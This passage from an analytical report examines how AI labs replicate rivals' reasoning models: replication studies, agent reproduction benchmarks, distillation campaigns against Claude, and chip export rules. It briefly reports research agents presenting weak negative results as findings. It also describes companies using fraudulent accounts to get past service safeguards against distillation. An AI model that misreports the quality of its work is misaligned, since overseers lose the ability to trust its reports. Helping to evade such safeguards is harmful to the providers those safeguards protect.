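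By this measure, an experienced group using the published method reached about two thirds of DeepSeek's score on its first attempt. Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper omitted critical details, and noted that other groups had similar trouble. The 17-point gap only roughly measures the effect of those details. It is five questions out of 30, and the group's final three-point lead over DeepSeek is one question. Each gain also depends on the fixes before it, so dynamic sampling might have added less if it had come first. DeepSeek did not publish its training questions either, so some of the gap may have come from the 17,000 questions that Yu's group collected.

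The group may not have found what DeepSeek had done. Both laboratories concluded that the usual clip ratio was too low, but the group set the limit at 1.28 and DeepSeek set it at 11.

Yu's group says that small changes in data or settings can build up during reinforcement learning until the outcome is quite different, and that careful analysis often failed to predict the effect of a modification. They therefore monitored several quantities during training, including the length of the answers and how varied they were. Reward on the training questions was a poor guide because it often had little connection with accuracy on new ones. Meta's engineers had learned to read the state of OPT's training in much the same way. The credits in Yu's paper list 18 people under infrastructure and six under the algorithm, which gives an idea of where the work lay.

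### The same score by another route

In the same month, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua published *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which reported a score of 48.1% from the same base model. They used PPO with the usual clip ratio and rewarded only correct answers. Like the ByteDance group, they removed a term that keeps a model close to its starting version.

The PPO setting that made the difference in DeepSeek's own comparison was crucial here too. Training was slow and unstable at the usual value of 0.95 but worked at 1.0. Models trained on 7,500 questions soon stopped improving, so the group collected about 129,000. It finished by training for 100 steps on about 13,000 hard questions, each of which the model had answered correctly fewer than four times in 64 attempts.

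Hu and colleagues report that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but steps differ in size. Each of theirs used 128 questions with 64 answers each, or 8,192 answers, while each of R1-Zero's used 512. If DeepSeek's run on the Alibaba model also used 512 answers a step, Open-Reasoner-Zero generated about 1.6 times as many answers in total. On the same assumption, the ByteDance group, with 8,192 answers a step and half of DeepSeek's steps, generated eight times as many. Some of the outsiders' success may therefore have come from using more compute on each update, which is easy to do without knowing a rival's settings.

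Open-Reasoner-Zero's narrow lead on MATH-500 (92.2% against 91.6%) means little. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that some of its problems had leaked into several open datasets, including Open-R1's, and Hu's group took part of its training data from Open-R1's.

Two company teams reached DeepSeek's score within about ten weeks, using different algorithms and different questions. Unpublished details mattered a good deal in their first attempts, but any combination that worked would do, even if it differed from DeepSeek's. Finding one took chips, free training software and people who could tell from a failing run what to change. In that respect the R1 paper was more useful than the written accounts of the TEA laser had been.

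Both teams also depended on Alibaba's base model. Hu's group applied its recipe to four sizes of the same model family, and scores on AIME 2024 rose from 1.0% with 0.5 billion parameters to 3.5% with 1.5 billion, 17.9% with 7 billion and 48.1% with 32 billion. The recipe was essentially the same each time, so it cannot explain those differences. Alibaba had published the weights but not the data used to train them, so the replicators could use the pretrained models without learning how to reproduce them.

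### When the developer withholds nothing

The American research institute Ai2 publishes the whole process for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that weights are only the final product of a complicated process, and that many kinds of research need the rest. *OLMo* (2024) lists what came with the first release, including the training code, the full text collection, the logs, tools to recover the order in which the data was used, and more than 500 copies of the model saved during training, one every 1,000 steps. Someone who repeats the training can compare the new model with the original throughout, whereas outsiders working on R1 had only a final score to aim at.

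*Olmo 3* (2025) shows how far this approach had come by the end of that year. Its 32-billion-parameter base model was the best fully open model of its size. In mathematics and code it beat the others by more than ten points, and it came within a few points of strong open-weight models. Public knowledge was therefore enough to produce a good base model of moderate size, at least for a team on its third generation of models.

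Some difficulties remain even with a release like this. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which investigates where reasoning models get their habit of writing "wait", used the saved copies of a version of Olmo 3 that Ai2 had trained with reinforcement learning. It could not place the final copy on its time axis, because Ai2 had not documented the step at which that copy was saved. Small omissions like this are typical even when nobody wants to hide anything. The logs record what the team did in training, but a reader still has to work out which choices would hold at ten times the size. A lab following the release also needs the chips, and repeating everything exactly would only produce Olmo 3, which trails the strongest open-weight models.

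Released code does not always run as intended, either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers from their open code and data. The attempt succeeded for two of them.

### Agents with a paper to reproduce

Human replicators bring years of experience to a paper, and nobody can separate what they read from what they already knew. AI agents allow a more uniform test, since researchers can give one model many papers under the same conditions. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this kind from OpenAI, used 20 prominent papers from the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML. Agents had to understand each paper, write the code and run the experiments from scratch.

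With help from the papers' authors, the researchers broke the work into 8,316 small tasks. A language model marks each task as completed or not, and the weighted marks add up to a score. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. The score includes partial credit, so this does not mean the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers. The agents did not outperform machine-learning PhDs who tried some of the same papers. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) notes that PaperBench's agents gained little after the first hour, whereas the ByteDance group was still finding fixes after weeks.

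Newer tests cover other sciences and check results more strictly. *PaperBenchX* (2026) covers 12 research areas and requires evidence that others can rerun. In *PRBench* (2026), a set of 30 tasks from physics papers, the best agent scored 34% and no agent reproduced a whole result. Several agents understood the methods moderately well but consistently failed to produce accurate data.

Of the new tests, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful for judging written knowledge. It sorts 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 by what their authors released. For each paper, it sets one number to reproduce, taken from the cheapest experiment that supports the main claim. An AI agent had to get that number by running an experiment itself, and a separate model checked the logs instead of relying on the agent's report.

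| What the paper's authors released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% (9 of 33) |
| Data only | Write the method from the text | 15% (5 of 33) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best results in the top two rows but reproduced only four of the 33 papers without code, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced five. Missing code seems to explain part of the drop, but the difference between nine successes and four could be chance, and papers without code may differ from the rest in other ways.

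Failed attempts used on average 29% of their chip time, so lack of compute was not the problem. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. The successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the new component against a published figure before they used much compute. In 76 other runs, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human attempts on the same machines, so they cannot tell how many of these misses came from the agent and how many from chance variation or the papers. For seven papers, a released file gave a different setting from the text.

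In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff reports trying to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the agents' 15%, because his papers and his standard of success were different. But it suggests that most published descriptions contain enough detail for a skilled, persistent reader to reproduce the work, and that many of the agents' failures were due to a lack of skill.

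Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger effort, a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to try to reproduce 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 (12%) reproduced fully. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper.

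If an agent rebuilt a result given only the paper's text, that would show that the text and what the model learned in training were together sufficient. It would be hard to separate the two. A model trained on thousands of papers and programs already knows the usual settings, so its success would be evidence about public knowledge as a whole rather than about one paper. The model may even have seen the original code, although this is less likely for papers published without any. Failure would be harder to interpret, because either the text or the agent may be at fault.

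RECLAIM probably understates what the best agents can do. It left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and it notes that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun code that already works.

### Agents with only a question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, a leading closed model, on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. They gave the agent only each paper's central question, not its method. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

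The agents did all the engineering without human help, and both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

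The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

In both this result and RECLAIM's, agents stopped with plenty of resources left, apparently because they could not judge whether the work was good enough. A published paper helps with that judgement by giving a direction and a number to reach. Kirgis's agents had neither, while the ByteDance group had both but still needed people who would treat a score of 30 as a problem to investigate.

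### From conference papers to frontier training runs

RECLAIM's largest experiments were limited to 96 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. R1's final reinforcement-learning runs took roughly 142,000 chip-hours, about 1,500 times as much, and pretraining its base model took far more than that.

Even within RECLAIM's narrow range of budgets, success falls as the budget grows. On the papers with the largest budgets, agents reproduced one result in 48 attempts and used 6.2% of their chip time. Salunkhe's group suspects that the larger papers are also more complicated, since more of them require a full training run. Frontier runs add difficulties that do not arise on one chip, such as the repeated machine failures in Meta's OPT run. Each mistake also costs far more, which rules out the cheap repetition that lets an agent learn from errors.

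RECLAIM's results support the expectation that a leading laboratory's agents would gain from having its code. The strongest agent's success rate was more than three times as high on papers with code, data and weights as on papers without code, though some of that difference arises because running an experiment is easier than building one. The same agent still failed on 20 of the 34 papers for which it had the original code, data and weights.

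## Training on a rival's outputs, and the restrictions of 2026

A laboratory that cannot work out a rival's method can still distil the rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. Qin's team in Shanghai, which had at first thought it unrealistic to match o1, turned to this approach. By 22 November 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, the team had trained a model on answers from OpenAI's models, and that model scored slightly higher than o1-preview on the AIME mathematics competition.

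DeepSeek had shown R1-Lite two days earlier, a lag of 69 days. DeepSeek's later paper describes a way to train a reasoning model without a teacher model. The Shanghai team had no such method, yet its lag was almost the same.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In the strict sense, distillation uses the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90% chance and "Sydney" 8%, the student trains towards both figures by reducing this quantity:

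loss = −Σ q log p

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Closed services mostly return only text, so a rival sees that the model wrote "Canberra" but not the probability it gave "Sydney". The rival then trains the student to reduce −log p for each token the teacher wrote, which is ordinary fine-tuning. Epoch AI points out that "distillation" is an inaccurate name for this, but nearly everyone uses it.

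Training on a teacher model's answers saves compute because the student does not have to find correct answers by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a question once in 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts to produce one correct answer to learn from. A teacher that solves it 70% of the time needs about 1.4 on average. The lab training the student also does not need to know which rewards, settings or data made the teacher so good.

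Qin's group started with a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. They collected olympiad problems with numerical answers, had a small OpenAI model rewrite the existing solutions in more detail, and fine-tuned Alibaba's model on the result. They then fine-tuned it again on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so the team had to word its prompts carefully to get long explanations.

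The student solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, which appears to have been the teacher. A lead of one problem means little, but the group had matched o1-preview using only standard fine-tuning. The paper criticises other groups for concealing their use of distillation, but it also withholds some details, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned a general-purpose model on 10,750 examples in English and Chinese, made from about 5,000 of o1's mathematical solutions. Its scores on two tests of general helpfulness rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. The model learned to reflect before answering, but it did not gain factual knowledge from the mathematical solutions, and its score on one Chinese test of general facts fell from 69.1 to 62.7.

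Qin and colleagues warn that the teacher's ability limits the student's, so a laboratory that relies on distillation will keep depending on its rivals' breakthroughs. A laboratory can partly overcome this limit by discarding the teacher's wrong answers, combining several teachers, or continuing with reinforcement learning afterwards. In this experiment, however, the student performed well below o1-mini.

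### The same models with and without a teacher

DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. Outside researchers at StepFun and Tsinghua built Open-Reasoner-Zero by training Qwen models with reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much a teacher can add.

| Size of the Qwen model | AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone | AIME 2024 after training on R1's answers |
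|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 32 billion | 48.1% | 72.6% |
| R1 itself, for comparison | | 79.8% |

The comparison is fairest at 32 billion parameters, because DeepSeek built the two smaller students on Qwen models that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. At that size, training on the teacher's outputs added more than 24 points.

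The table also shows that smaller students learn less from R1. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure the largest student is almost the same size and the smallest is about 25 times smaller. Knowledge declines more than mathematical ability as the student shrinks. Between R1 and the smallest student, the score on MATH-500 falls from 97.3% to 83.9%, while the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls from 71.5% to 33.8%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

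A laboratory needs little data to train on a rival's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, about one 3,700th of what DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. It also estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

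Estimates of how much compute distillation saves are rough and seem to depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI compared the distilled Qwen models with larger models of similar ability and found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA, but by a factor of hundreds or more on mathematics. Across a broad range of abilities, its weak guess is a several-fold saving, which would only partly make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Part of its evidence is that Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a sixth as many tokens as comparable open models, but distillation was only one step in Ai2's process.

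### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

Lambert argues that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own trial and error, to reason well across many kinds of task. A teacher model's examples show what to do in the situations the teacher reached, but the student model makes different mistakes and ends up in situations that no example covers.

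Suppose a student model copies each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from an error. It will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. This may be one reason followers trail further on long tasks than on short ones. Reinforcement learning lets the student practise recovering from its own errors.

A rival's model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against written criteria. According to Anthropic, other campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. A follower can get a grader or practice tasks this way that it would otherwise have to build.

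According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using Claude to develop its internal training software and to research model designs and practice environments. If this is true, Claude was doing an engineer's work inside a laboratory that trails Anthropic, which bears directly on whether AI systems can supply know-how that an outside organisation lacks. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how much the work contributed.

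### What the American companies allege

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and accuses at least seven.

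| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

These figures do not reliably show a trend, because they cover different periods and Anthropic's detection may have improved. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September count is five times as large but involves only about 3,500 accounts, so the two counts probably describe somewhat different activity.

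Anthropic's account shows how quickly a follower can collect data. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba's traffic peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, each with a fixed instruction designed to make Claude write out its reasoning. If those exchanges were as long as MiniMax's appear to have been (about 7,700 tokens each), a day at that peak would have yielded about 23 billion tokens, nearly six times what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1.

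Some of that traffic may not have gone into training. According to Infobae, Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly passed some of its paying customers' questions to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot could also have kept those answers as training examples.

Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The agencies' alert supports Anthropic's account, but they may have relied partly on evidence from the American companies. Anthropic also has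 an interest in the conclusion, because it supports chip export controls and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

### Replies and doubts

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its results, telling China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a 26 November Reuters report in The Business Times. DeepSeek had already denied that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning.

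Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, another Reuters report, carried by NDTV. Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found that distillation had become normal industrial practice in China. They also noted that distillation is legal and widespread elsewhere, and that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

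Moonshot's explanation and Anthropic's could both be true, because a better architecture helps most in pretraining and distillation helps most in post-training. thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, a commentary published soon after the model's launch, says distillation clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story". It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the leaders, and judges that its post-training was closer, partly because of distillation. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, which explains many of its gains without any help from Claude. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* similarly says that the volumes do not prove that the Chinese models are copies.

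Hacking tests may help distinguish skills a model learned from a rival's outputs from those its own laboratory developed. Anthropic's service blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a rival can collect few answers to train on. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than on general tests. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, the test built from Chrome's flaws, against 76.2% for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference.

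The Decoder's suggestion is plausible, but other evidence counts against it. In US government tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better at hacking than at most other tasks, although Zhipu is also one of the accused companies. The hardest exploits also need long chains of reasoning, which open models handle badly for other reasons.

The same article reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced public model. Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. If that case was the attempt on Fable that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu, the report does not support Kratsios's claim. Moonshot released K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so Fable's outputs could have influenced K3's post-training but hardly its pretraining.

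### Tighter services and tighter chip rules

Anthropic began to protect its service against distillation months before the American government restricted chip rental. When it released Fable in June, it had the weaker Opus 4.8 answer any request that its filters flagged as distillation, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains. According to Infobae, Zhipu found Fable's defences harder to get past, so it gave up on Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

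Later changes concerned "thinking blocks", the records of Claude's reasoning that the service passes back and forth in a long conversation. *Preserved thinking*, from Anthropic, explains that customers with new accounts can no longer edit the messages around a thinking block on the autumn models. From Fable 5.2 onwards, the rule covers every account. Anthropic says Moonshot recovered Claude's reasoning by replaying material from one session in another, and the rule probably blocks methods like this.

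These defences may not last. In July, Uren (2026) predicted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the effort would fail. Anthropic itself describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, and it found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It requires licences for arrangements above roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek's final reinforcement learning run for R1 used 512 chips and would probably fall below the threshold, but pretraining a new flagship takes far more chips. Operators that were already renting out chips have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

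Reports of the effects appeared within days. They vary a good deal in how directly anyone observed what they describe.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its planned release in November, partly because of safeguards against distillation | Reuters, with one unnamed person for the cause | The delay has happened |
| Safeguards have slowed Moonshot, which now distils from Google's and Meta's models | Reuters, one unnamed person | Reported as happening |
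| Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more | Reuters, one unnamed person | Expected, if it loses all overseas chips |
| Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia | The Information, cited by Reuters | Reported; Moonshot declined to comment |
| Data centres in Asia have spare capacity | Bloomberg, cited by Tom's Hardware | Reported as happening |
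| Harder distillation is a problem for DeepSeek | The Information, cited by Tom's Hardware | Reported as happening |
| Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind | Tom's Hardware, without a named source | Expected |

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* bases its nine-month figure on Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months, plus an allowance for the new restrictions. It also presents a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a gap in general intelligence, although Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 refers to hacking. The article compares Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 points with Fable 5.2's 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, whose tests had changed weeks before. Raschka's lag for K3.1 Pro is much shorter, at 64 days. That model's training predates the chip rule, so a nine-month lag remains possible, but no one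 has measured one.

### Two changes at once

A researcher who compares Chinese lags in the summer of 2026 with those in the summer of 2027 will see the combined effect of two causes, fewer chips and the loss of rivals' outputs. The two multiply, as the quality of a recipe and the amount of compute do. Suppose a follower's training run takes three months. Losing half its chips would make it take six. Losing its rivals' outputs would make it take nine, if it then needed three times the compute. Losing both would make it take 18.

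Chips alone then add three months to the delay and outputs alone add six, but together they add 15, so neither has a fixed share. Anthropic makes a related argument that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

GLM-5.5 was already late when existing rentals still had almost three months to run, so the rule is unlikely to have caused that part of the delay. This makes GLM-5.5 the best evidence so far that safeguards alone can slow a follower, but the evidence is weak. The source said only that safeguards were part of the cause. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, so ordinary engineering trouble could also have delayed it. Some data centres may also have turned Chinese customers away before the rule required it.

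### Data that would separate them

The best data would be each laboratory's monthly chip use, the share of its training text that came from rivals, and its planned and actual release dates. Only the laboratories have these. Outsiders can still look for patterns that only one of the two causes would produce.

| What to compare | If lost outputs explain the delay | If lost chips explain the delay |
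|---|---|---|
| Companies that use Chinese chips | They slow down about as much as the others | They keep pace |
| Post-training and pretraining | Post-training falls behind first, for example in coding and agent tasks | Pretraining falls behind, for example in factual knowledge |
| Skills that leaders block, such as advanced hacking | Little changes, because there was little to copy | They slip along with everything else |
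| Number and size of new base models | About the same | Fewer or smaller |

The most promising evidence would come from comparing companies that the changes affect differently. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and is exposed to both changes. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so the rental rule should affect it less. American developers of open-weight models, such as Amazon, keep their chips and serve as a baseline for changes that affect everybody, including faster progress by the leaders and new versions of the tests. If Moonshot's lag grew by five months, DeepSeek's by three and Amazon's by one, then one month of Moonshot's increase would come from the common causes, two from lost outputs, and two from lost chips and any interaction between the two losses.

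The real comparison will be less tidy, because moving to Huawei's chips will also take DeepSeek time and Amazon may change its priorities. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models is a bigger problem, because a follower that switches to another company's models still has outputs to train on. Only a company that has lost access to good models' outputs but still has enough chips can show how much of its speed came from its own know-how.

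## How much of the gap compute explains

To separate the effect of chips from the effect of rivals' outputs, we can ask how far behind a follower would be if a shortage of compute were its only handicap. The answer depends on the size of the shortage and on how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls.

### A tenth of the compute

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The two Chinese companies published their accounts when they went public in January 2026, but the figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its own projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

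| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Zhipu, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving customers | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| Total, scaled to a full year | $6,800 million | $240 million | $384 million |
| Anthropic's total as a multiple | | 28 | 18 |

Each company is therefore further behind than the tenfold figure suggests. Doubling Zhipu's half-year figure probably overstates the multiple, because its spending was growing fast. Anthropic's lead over the two combined is about sevenfold for research and training alone.

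Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the compute might keep up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying their methods, or training on their outputs. A method that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so Epoch AI asks which of the three helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

A shortage of chips pushes a company towards efficient designs, and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute in a small run than in a huge one. But leading labs can test more ideas, and some ideas show their value only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which describes a literature review by a University of Chicago team, reports that researchers needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate the largest past advances, and could not simply scale them up from smaller versions.

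Leaders copy followers too, because they also read the followers' papers. Epoch AI cites an economics study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research by 10%. The study doesn't measure catching up, but Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could offset a tenfold shortage of compute. Distillation, by contrast, favours the poorer company, and Epoch AI guesses that it makes the gap several times smaller without closing it.

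Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, but cautions that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this. The conclusion is about who can lead, so it is compatible with followers staying a few months behind for years.

### What the experiments buy

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend less than half of their research compute on final training runs. Followers like these would spend most of their research compute on final runs if they could learn everything they needed from the leaders.

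They took each company's total from its accounts and estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP involved. Zhipu's GLM-4.6, for example, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Denain and Wu assumed chips with a top speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, which are in the middle of their ranges, the run would have needed:

4.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 4.9 million chip-hours, or $11 million

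The last three rows of the table follow from their totals and percentages.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | MiniMax, year to September 2025 | Zhipu, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |
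| Other spending per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

These figures are rough. Denain and Wu's total for MiniMax covers 12 months but nearly equals Epoch AI's total for nine, so one of the periods is probably wrong. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending.

"Everything else" covers trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Much of it could be the work of gaining know-how that publications do not supply. DeepSeek, for example, tried tree search and process rewards before settling on a simpler recipe for R1. A follower that has read every paper still has to find out which methods work with its own data and at its own scale.

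The money could also pay for new research. Chinese companies have published original designs, and MiniMax makes video models as well as language models. If so, a high share of spending on experiments reflects ambition and is weak evidence of how hard the leaders' results are to reproduce.

Denain and Wu looked at whether final runs take a larger share of compute at followers than at the leader, since a company that is catching up should be able to skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction and Zhipu hardly does. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would drop to about 12%, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes video research. Three companies are too few to show whether followers differ from the leader.

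Better accounts might not settle the question either, because one experiment can both reproduce a known result and develop something new. The ByteDance group that set out to match DeepSeek's reinforcement learning result ended up publishing a new algorithm.

The absolute sums are more informative than the shares. MiniMax and Zhipu spent 2% to 4% as much as OpenAI on work outside final runs. OpenAI was also paying for research that never reached a product, and the followers' models were not as good as the leaders'. Even so, the followers must have obtained much of what OpenAI and others had learned without paying to rediscover it. They still ran experiments of their own, which shows that they had to work out some of the know-how themselves.

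### How fast a given result gets cheaper

"Algorithmic progress" usually means the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Part of that fall comes from better data rather than better algorithms. At a rate of 3x a year, the same result takes a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two. Published estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

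A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed this relationship, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

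capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, across three generations of Llama, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

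The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of about 4x, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives about 20x. The sample also excludes distilled models, because the aim was to measure the effect of compute used in a model's own training run.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, measures something closer to a follower's position. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, the analysis lists the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute needed. This estimate counts every means of saving compute, including distillation.

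The median across score levels was 16x a year. An average weighted toward levels with better data was 57x, rounded to 60x in the analysis. Seven and a half months after Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the same company's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had made up for weak recipes with compute. He withdrew that point after a rerun without them gave a median of 16x and an average of 44x. His other objection is harder to answer, since the slopes for individual scores ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. He also noted that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer.

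Shah still agreed that 3x is too low for catching up. His forecast for the following year implied about 13x, close to the MIRI analysis's 20x (80% interval: 2x to 200x). Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so both forecasts would be hard to check.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
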